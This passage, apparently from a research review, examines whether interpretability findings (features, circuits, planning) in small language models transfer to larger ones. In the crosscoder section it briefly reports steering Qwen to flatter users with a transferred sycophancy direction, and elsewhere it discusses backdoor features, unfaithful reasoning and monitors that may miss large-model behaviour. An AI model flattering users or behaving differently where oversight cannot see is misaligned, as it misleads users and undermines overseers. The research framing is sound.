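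$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's activity across the tokens, $v_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ in Mamba, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The score is the correlation with the best partner in the other model.

Suppose a bridge feature in one model has activities (0, 4, 0, 0) on four tokens. A feature in the other model with activities (0, 8, 0, 0) correlates with it perfectly, because correlation ignores scale. A feature with activities (0, 4, 4, 0), which also fires on the third token, has a correlation of only 0.58 with it.

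The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Flaws in the dictionaries also affect its results, so a feature with no match in the other model's dictionary may still exist in that model.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched features between Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and between two generations of Gemma 2B, and found the closest agreement in the middle layers. Since those models were close in size, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Semantic Convergence* by comparing Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B.

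After pairing the features, they compared the directions of the two sets with two measures. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) measures how well a linear transformation can align the sets. It reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, while randomly paired features scored below 0.04. RSA (representational similarity analysis) compares the distances between features inside each model, and it never rose above 0.22. So the two sets align fairly well after rotating and stretching, but two concepts that are close together in the 2B model may not be close in the 9B model.

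Even the finding that middle layers are most alike depends on the measure, because the plain correlation between matched features was highest between the models' early layers and between their last ones. Son and colleagues still suggest that practitioners could build tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. I think that goes well beyond their evidence, because features that fire on the same words may affect the two models' outputs differently.

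### What a small model's activity leaves out

Matching each feature to its best partner gives little information about what else the larger model contains. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained a simple map from one model's residual stream to another's, $h_B \approx h_A P + b$, and a second map in the opposite direction. They could then start processing a text in one model and finish in the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

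| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Started in small, finished in large | Started in large, finished in small | Large model's activity mapped down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

When a linear map passed activity from Gemma 2 2B to the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the combined model predicted worse than the 2B model alone. The 9B model's later layers evidently depend on inputs that a linear map can't produce from the 2B model's activity. GPT-2 medium, given GPT-2 small's activity in the same way, did about as well as GPT-2 small alone.

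The last column is the most relevant to size. There, the large model's activations are mapped to a vector of the small model's width and back, without the small model computing anything. In Gemma this raised the loss by 13 per cent. The true gap may be larger, because the two maps were also trained to undo each other, which encourages them to preserve information the small model doesn't represent.

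Chen and colleagues tested which features carry over between models by transferring GPT-2 small's dictionary to GPT-2 medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became something like "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings.

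If that holds for modern models, it complicates safety research, because features for sycophancy or backdoors are semantic and so belong to the group whose transfer is hardest to predict. But the experiment used two small, old models and an imperfect way of sorting the features.

Steering directions also transferred unevenly between models. A direction that made one of the Gemma models answer in another language often worked in the other model after being mapped to it, but it worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more frequent languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

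### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this with base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The method works as follows:

1. An aligner cuts each model's tokens into stretches that spell out the same text, so the models can have different tokenizers.
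2. Each model has its own encoder, which scores every feature in the common dictionary.
3. The scores are put on one scale and added up, and the 128 features with the highest totals become active for all four models. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model picks the features by itself, so that each model can later use the dictionary alone.
4. Each model has its own decoder, and so its own direction for each feature. Training rewards each decoder for rebuilding its own model's activity, both from that model's feature scores and from the other models' scores.

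What the models share is therefore the list of features and when each one fires, while the directions differ.

When each model selected features independently, all four selected the same 59 of the 128 on an average token, or about 46 per cent. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The correlation between models' activity on the same feature was 1.8 times that for separately trained features matched afterwards.

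These figures aren't a neutral measure of agreement, because training rewarded it. Ognev and colleagues later ran a better test. They froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to train it, training only a new encoder, decoder and offsets. Hunyuan 1.8B, from another company, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own, and Qwen3.5 2B, which has a partly different architecture, came within 3 per cent.

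All four original models have about 1 billion parameters, so the study can't show what a larger model adds. Ognev and colleagues list larger scale as untested. They also used only English text and examined each model at about 85 per cent of its depth. Running the same procedure on Gemma 3 1B and 27B would test much more directly whether larger models learn new features.

Even models of equal size don't seem to use their shared features in the same way. Scores for how well a description fits the texts that activate a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether the feature has the described effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Steering pushed all four models towards the same concept in the examples the researchers tried, so the shared features have some common function, though the researchers describe it as partial.

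They also searched for higher-level features by taking 13 kinds of concept from earlier interpretability work and writing eight matched pairs of texts for each. Most candidate features failed, often because they responded to a text's topic rather than the concept. The six they report include one that responds to evaluative wording in two languages. All four small models therefore share some abstract features, though these were not easy to find.

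### Why joint training finds so much in common

Training one dictionary on two models tends to exaggerate what they share. For example, a dictionary might have room for one more feature. A feature that both models have would lower the error by 1 in each, or 2 in total, while one that only the larger model has would lower that model's error by 1.5. Training would keep the shared feature, even though the other would lower the larger model's error more.

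Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct this. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models together, with a decoder direction $d_i^A$ for feature $i$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. Researchers usually judge how specific a feature is to model A from the lengths of the two directions:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

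A value of 1 means only model A has the feature, and 0.5 means the models share it equally. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model by fixing the other model's direction at zero. These features made up 5 per cent of their main dictionary. In Qwen they found a feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and in Llama they found one for American exceptionalism. In a second dictionary, for GPT-OSS 20B and an 8B model from DeepSeek, they found a GPT-OSS feature that controls the model's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text.

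None of these looks like an effect of size. They probably reflect what each developer trained its model to do, and two 8B models differ in this way as easily as a 20B and an 8B model. The 5 per cent is a design choice, not a measurement of how much the models differ. In a test on artificial data, the reserved features recovered more of the true differences but produced more false positives.

The same dictionary gave good evidence that Llama and Qwen have something in common. The researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama and rebuilt it in Qwen from the shared features it most resembled. Qwen then flattered users in ways very similar to Llama's. The closest single feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the Llama direction, so the models' agreement involves a combination of features rather than a single one.

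### The idea that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on similar representations of the world as they become larger and more capable. If so, a small model would contain a rougher version of a large model's representations, and studying the small model would be a reasonable way to learn about the large one.

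Koepke and colleagues disputed the extent of the convergence in 2026, as Ognev and colleagues note. The features that models share across languages give another reason for doubt. Bogdanov and Huang used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Their special dictionary raised this similarity by as much as 0.67 in Llama 3.2 3B, yet the shared features became more interchangeable at only 7 of the 17 layers they tested. That experiment compared languages inside one model, but representations in different models can also have the same shape without later layers treating them the same way.

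### From Dallas to Austin at three sizes

Comparing circuits is a stricter test than comparing features because circuits include how the model uses what it represents. The most-studied example is a question with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed the answer by replacing the Texas features.

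Researchers from five organisations looked for the same step in Gemma 2 2B and reported the result in a joint post on Neuronpedia. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". The circuit also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and Ameisen say that Gemma's circuits for such questions "look similar" to Claude's, although Claude is much larger and more capable.

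Comparing circuit diagrams by eye does not show how much each route contributes to the answer. Suppose "Austin" needs a score of 1 to be chosen over other answers. The shortcut might contribute 1.2 and the Texas route 0.4 in a small model, with the amounts reversed in a large model. The two diagrams would have the same boxes and arrows, but switching off the Texas route would change only the large model's answer, because its shortcut contributes just 0.4. To call the circuits the same, researchers would have to show that they respond alike to the same changes. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for these two models.

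Two later studies used different tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder, and got results analogous to Anthropic's. Avoiding a transcoder matters because one could impose the same kind of structure on every model it describes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the attention heads of Gemma 2 2B. It found that a feed-forward block in layer 17 makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations at the word "Dallas", and that this head carries "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The paper describes no separate step for Texas. The head may be part of the shortcut, or the Texas step may happen earlier, at the word "Dallas", where a method focused on attention would be less likely to show it.

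### Other circuits that researchers have reproduced

The Neuronpedia post reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret others. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. The model uses them to interpret "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". For a word that rhymes with "bent", small models combine features for endings such as "-nt" and "-en" with one for "-ent" itself. The researchers say the mechanisms in small models are often less exciting than those in Haiku.

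Another test used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes features that do this, but its account differs somewhat from the one Hanna and colleagues reached for the same model with other methods. Many of Goodfire's features respond only to a narrow range of years, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

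Two circuit diagrams can differ even when the model is the same, and diagrams of different models can look alike because of the tool used to make them. For example, other researchers have evidence that models store numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas transcoder circuits break this up into a table of separate cases. If transcoders do that at every model size, a small and a large model will look alike partly because transcoders break up the computation in both of them.

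*A Implies B* (2024) traced, without transcoders, how Mistral 7B solves a small logic puzzle. Some attention heads find the relevant rule, others move information about it, others process the facts, and others make the decision. Gemma 2 9B had heads with strikingly similar attention patterns in all four roles. According to the paper, it is too early to tell how similar the two circuits are. The two models are also about the same size, so the comparison doesn't test whether small and large models share circuits.

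### When the small model's version is weaker or missing

The Dallas circuit is the best example of a structure found in models of every size examined, from 2 billion parameters up to Claude. The question is simple and web text often mentions states and their capitals, so even small models benefit from learning the intermediate step.

In Hanna and Ameisen's study, Qwen3 4B and 8B had a circuit for choosing "an" before "accountant", but it was too weak to be reliable. A researcher who studied only the 4B model could therefore identify the mechanism correctly but underestimate how much a larger model depends on it. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the researcher would find almost no evidence of the mechanism.

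Gemma 3 27B holds the rhyme at the line break, but Llama 3.1 70B, also a large model, doesn't. A researcher therefore can't safely infer whether a model does this from a small model or from a large one in another family, and has to examine the model itself.

It is hard to know in advance which of these situations applies. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it depends on a model's capacity and on how complex, common and important a task is in training, so that models learn to plan one task at a time. On that view, common and simple skills should carry over best, and the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, which is complex and uncommon in ordinary text, should carry over less well.

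### Small models as stand-ins in safety research

Small open models are good for developing methods because experiments on them take little compute and anyone can repeat them. They are also a good source of hypotheses. If Gemma 2 2B has a Texas step, it makes sense to look for one in a larger model, and the search will be quicker because the researcher knows what to look for.

Failing to find something in a small model is much weaker evidence about larger models than finding it. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study one of Anthropic's most safety-relevant examples, reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because Qwen3 models up to 14B struggle with tasks that complex. If a monitor raises no alarms on such a model, the model may be unable to do what the monitor is meant to detect.

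A detector moved from a small model to a large one should also be checked again. Chen and colleagues found that a probe trained on Pythia 70M worked nearly as well on Pythia 160M once it was translated to the larger model, but their results with language directions in Gemma show that success on average can hide failures in particular cases. A more modest use of small models is to save computing. In the Pythia pair, starting the larger model's dictionary from a translated copy of the small model's reduced the computing needed for training by 30 to 50 per cent, and further training can correct whatever didn't transfer.

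Gallifant and colleagues report another use, in which small models equipped with dictionary features predicted the actions of larger ones. They suggest using this to oversee models that are hard to examine directly. It could be useful, but it predicts the large model's behaviour without examining its internals. If the large model acted differently for a reason the small one doesn't represent, the prediction would fail where oversight matters most.

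### Tools that larger open models still lack

Researchers could rely less on stand-ins if they could trace circuits in large open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described a package of the same name that worked with models of up to 14B parameters, compared with 2B for earlier open software. The package was designed to run with the whole model on one graphics processor. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 140 GB of memory for running their experiments quickly on models up to 14B. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 70B model would take up all 140 GB, leaving no room for transcoders.

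The larger obstacle is the lack of transcoders for large models, which Hanna and Ameisen say is why so little work exists at that scale. Llama 3.3 70B appeared in Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, but its main public dictionary covers only one layer, and tracing a circuit requires a dictionary for every layer. For Gemma 3, the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku exists only for models of up to 1B parameters.

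Using neurons is one way around this, since they are already part of the model and need no extra training, but a single neuron is usually harder to interpret than a feature. The other gap is attention, which researchers are starting to address. Neuronpedia now hosts a tool from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that includes attention in the circuits. With such a tool on a 27B or 70B model, researchers could check directly why some models retrieve a rhyme from the line break and others don't.

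## Why larger models might form these structures

Larger open models more often choose "an" to match a noun they haven't written yet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. Size could cause this because a larger model has room for more features, and because it may get further in learning useful patterns during training. But the cause could also be the training objective, the tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant, or differences in training text and architecture. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, and a few experiments have changed one factor while holding the rest fixed.

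### Room for rarer concepts

A model with few dimensions has to leave some features out, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when they stored only the two most important ones. A small language model should likewise represent mostly common patterns, and a larger one should add rarer concepts. Features for treachery or insecure code might therefore be missing from small models because these concepts are rare, not because they are abstract. Researchers could test this by comparing an abstract concept with a concrete one that appears equally often in the training data, such as the name of an obscure chemical. If small models lack both, rarity is the better explanation.

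This explanation fits shared language features less well. One feature for smallness that works in English, French and Chinese takes up a third of the capacity of three separate features. A small model has less capacity, so it should share more, yet Lindsey and colleagues found less overlap between languages in the smaller of their two models.

Larger models may share more features across languages because they have capacity for more connections to each concept. A concept itself may take little capacity, but the connections take more, because each language needs its own route from its words to the concept and back. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a small model keeps a feature or a route only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.0001. A concept that appears on one English token in 1,000, and lowers the loss by 1 each time, lowers the average loss by 0.001, so the model keeps it.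 If the Chinese word appears on one token in 100,000, the Chinese route lowers the average loss by only 0.00001, so the model doesn't keep it and predicts the Chinese text from neighbouring characters instead. An English paragraph and its Chinese translation then activate few features in common, although the model never built a second concept. In a larger model the threshold might drop to 0.000005. The model would then keep the Chinese route, and connecting it to the existing concept would take less capacity than building another.

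On this account, sharing should be low overall in a small model but high for whatever it can do in both languages. Bogdanov and Huang measured sharing only on maths problems that a model had solved in all six languages. Within the Qwen3 family, the shared fraction was no higher at 4B than at 1.7B, as the account predicts. But this is weak support, because the two models solved different sets of problems. A proper test would use the same problems for every model and subtract the overlap between unrelated texts.

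### A late and small saving

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning emerges late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to anticipate a word and what that word requires of the words before it, and these requirements differ from task to task. Models may therefore learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss.

The a/an dataset, in which 22.9 per cent of the answers need "an", gives a sense of how little there is to gain. A model that knows only this frequency has an average loss on the article of

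$$-0.229\ln 0.229 - 0.771\ln 0.771 \approx 0.54,$$

so perfect planning can save at most 0.54 per article. If one token in 1,000 were an article of this kind, which is probably generous, the saving would be about 0.0005 per token. The GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained had a total loss of 3.28. Couplets are far rarer than articles, so the saving from planning them is presumably smaller still.

Small models might not plan because they learn planning late, in which case training them for long enough should eventually produce it. They might also lack the capacity, in which case they will never learn it. Hanna and Ameisen lean towards this second explanation for couplets. They hypothesize that a model can be too small to learn both a/an planning and rhyme planning, and that it learns a/an planning because that matters more to the loss. Their experiments compare finished models, so they can't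 distinguish the two explanations.

Wu and colleagues' sine task shows that a model can learn to prepare ahead for something it rarely needs. In some versions, the model needed the sum of sines only with probability $p$ at each position, and otherwise had to repeat the current number. At $p = 0.01$, a sine computed in advance goes unused about 90 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The two-layer model still learned to compute it. Its loss, divided by $p$, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. It did better when every position needed the sum, so rarity did make the preparation worse. However, the network had almost nothing else to learn, whereas a language model has to use the same parameters for thousands of other patterns.

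Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens GPT-2's prediction of the next one. They trained a second model that read the ordinary GPT-2's stored activity at earlier positions but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than ordinary GPT-2's. The difference is small, but a model this small prepares very little, and the result doesn't show how much planning a line of verse would worsen next-token prediction.

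### Training that supplies the right answer

During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text from the true earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan even when the task is easy.

The task is to find a path through a graph. Several separate paths lead from one start node, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the paths are 5→3→8→2 and 5→6→4→1, and the goal is 1. The model is given the individual links in random order, then the start and the goal, and must write 5, 6, 4, 1. Working backwards makes this simple, since 1 comes from 4, 4 from 6, and 6 from 5.

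Teacher forcing lets the model predict most nodes without planning. To predict the 4, the model sees the correct 6 and only has to look up the link that begins with 6. This works for every node except the first one after the start, where two links begin with 5. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only that first node still trains it to plan. Predicting that node correctly requires chaining several lookups, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong, so a nearly correct method gets no partial credit. With five steps and ten candidate operations for each, there are $10^5$ combinations to search.

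Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, the models' accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as picking a path at random. When given a randomly chosen first node, they followed that path to its end in nearly every setting. A pretrained GPT-2 large failed as badly as a small model trained from scratch.

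Two changes to the training did help:

- When the models had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. Each node then follows from the one before it, and no planning is necessary.
- When the researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens with an uninformative symbol, the shortcut disappeared. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and did well on new examples. In one case the researchers tracked in detail, GPT-2 large got the later nodes right sooner in training than the earlier ones, as one would expect if it worked back from the goal.

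*The Factorization Curse* (2024) treats the second method as an intermediate step and proposes a training objective that doesn't depend on left-to-right order at all.

A similar argument applies to couplets. Most poems in the training text were written by people who planned the rhyme, so the earlier words in the line usually lead up to it. A model that doesn't plan ahead can then predict the rhyme quite well. It does worse only when it writes its own line, which never happens in pre-training. The parallel is imperfect, because knowing the rhyme in advance should also help a little with predicting the words in the middle of the line, and teacher forcing rewards that.

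Teacher forcing can explain why planning is rare, but not by itself why planning increases with model size, because developers pre-train both small and large models this way. The increase needs one of the other explanations as well, for example that a larger model can learn from a weaker signal.

### What reinforcement learning could change

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a score for its output. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written itself, so if it begins badly, it has to continue from that beginning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, an idea they draw from Bachmann and Nagarajan's work and haven't tested.

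Whether reinforcement learning creates pressure to plan depends on what the score rewards. Small Qwen3 models write "there are 1 dog", and a grader that checks only the number would give this full marks. In the path task, a model that guesses among five paths reaches the goal one time in five, and the score shows which guesses were right. The first node gave it the same information under teacher forcing, so the chain of lookups should be no easier to find. Reinforcement learning might help more if the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, because it could then write the path in reverse. But a model that can plan in writing may be under less pressure to plan in its internal activity.

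*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also treats planning as finding a path on a graph, but identifies a separate advantage of reinforcement learning. Training on fixed examples is limited by how many good examples exist, whereas reinforcement learning produces new ones as the model explores. If that is what matters, the improvement comes from more varied data, not from the model having to continue after a bad start.

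*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to a before-and-after test. It compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, testing each with and without a written plan taken from human solutions. The plans made the base model worse on every benchmark but one, GSM8K, which contains elementary problems. The trained models mostly kept their performance when given the plans, but on AIME24, the hardest of the five benchmarks, they also did better without them. The paper takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning promotes internal strategies. It could equally mean that the trained models had become better at ignoring unhelpful instructions, since the study examined only answers, not internal activity. None of these studies measured latent planning in the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

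### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Instruction tuning is easier to study because developers often release a model both before and after it. *What's the plan?* compared such pairs and found that the tuned versions generally rhymed more often and scored higher on planning. Its rhyming measures all correlate with one another, so tuning may mainly strengthen a model's tendency to rhyme when someone asks for a couplet, and the higher planning scores may be a by-product.

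For code, the evidence comes from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, which classified 24 of 60 programming problems that the tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If both groups were equally hard for the base model, all six failures would fall in the planned group only about 1.3 per cent of the time. However, the comparison favours the tuned model because the study left out every problem that the tuned model couldn't solve, including any that only the base model could.

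The base model's failures looked more like bad plans than missing ones. When writing a formula for the $n$th tetrahedral number, both the base and tuned models prepared the "2" in $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, but the base model also prepared a minus sign and wrote $1+2(n-1)$. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another problem, the tuned model planned to sort a list of digits, whereas the base model planned to use a "max" function and never sorted them.

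The researchers used feature dictionaries trained on the base model for both the base and tuned versions, which biases their method somewhat toward the conclusion that tuning only refines planning. Those dictionaries might lack a planning feature that tuning created. The line-break plans in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B support the conclusion without this problem. Steering those plans also works in the base versions, so whatever makes them possible was already present after pre-training.

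Tuning can't explain the main trend with size either, since the base Qwen3 models also got better at choosing "an" as they grew.

### Text and architecture

Ma and Rui tie the formation of a planning site to "specific model scale and architecture". But the model families they compared also differ in training text and tokenizer, so the results can't isolate the effect of architecture.

In the path-finding experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the task and the training signal fixed and tried two architectures, transformers and the attention-free Mamba. Both failed in the same way. The result on that task depended on the training signal rather than the architecture, although two architectures are a small sample.

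Changing only the training text can also improve planning. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary teacher forcing on the same kind of path task but added hints to the training examples that named a subgoal further along the path. With one version of these hints, the model solved longer problems. Titles, outlines and abstracts in ordinary text similarly indicate what comes later, so two models of equal size could plan differently because one saw more text of this kind.

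How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found this across artificial grammars, path-finding and natural language by compressing models' activity into short codes and measuring how much information the codes carried about later output. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use. Like a probe, this method measures what the activity contains, not what the model does with it. But the result suggests that two models might seem to differ in planning ability because they were trained on different tasks.

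### An experiment that would isolate size

To separate the effect of size from that of training, researchers would have to train their own set of models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and objective, and save snapshots along the way. They would need to compare the models at equal loss as well as after equal amounts of text. A large model reaches a given loss sooner, so a comparison after equal text mixes the effect of its size with how far it has learned. They should measure planning with tests that don't need a feature dictionary, such as recall of "an" and patching at the line break.

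| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Width and depth, separately | Small models never plan, however long they train |
| Order of learning | Length of training, at a fixed size | Small models start to plan once they reach the loss at which large ones did |
| Training signal | The objective, at a fixed size | Planning increases without any added parameters |
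| Tuning | Supervised tuning, reinforcement learning or more pre-training, from one base model | Planning increases more in a tuned copy than in the one with extra pre-training |
| Text or architecture | One of the two, at a fixed size | Models of equal size differ as much as Gemma and Llama do |

The Pythia family comes closest to the first two rows, because its developers trained every size on the same text and published snapshots. But Wu and colleagues' experiments with it used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, and researchers have found the line-break plan only in models of 9 billion or more. A full experiment would therefore require pre-training several models with at least 9 billion parameters.

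The experiment in the tuning row would take far fewer resources. Qwen3 4B would be a good model to start with because its circuit for "an" works only some of the time, which leaves room for improvement. Researchers could train one copy of the base model on supervised examples, another with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and a third on more ordinary text, then count how often each writes "an" before "accountant". The reward would have to depend on the whole phrase, because if "a accountant" earned full marks, training would not correct the article.
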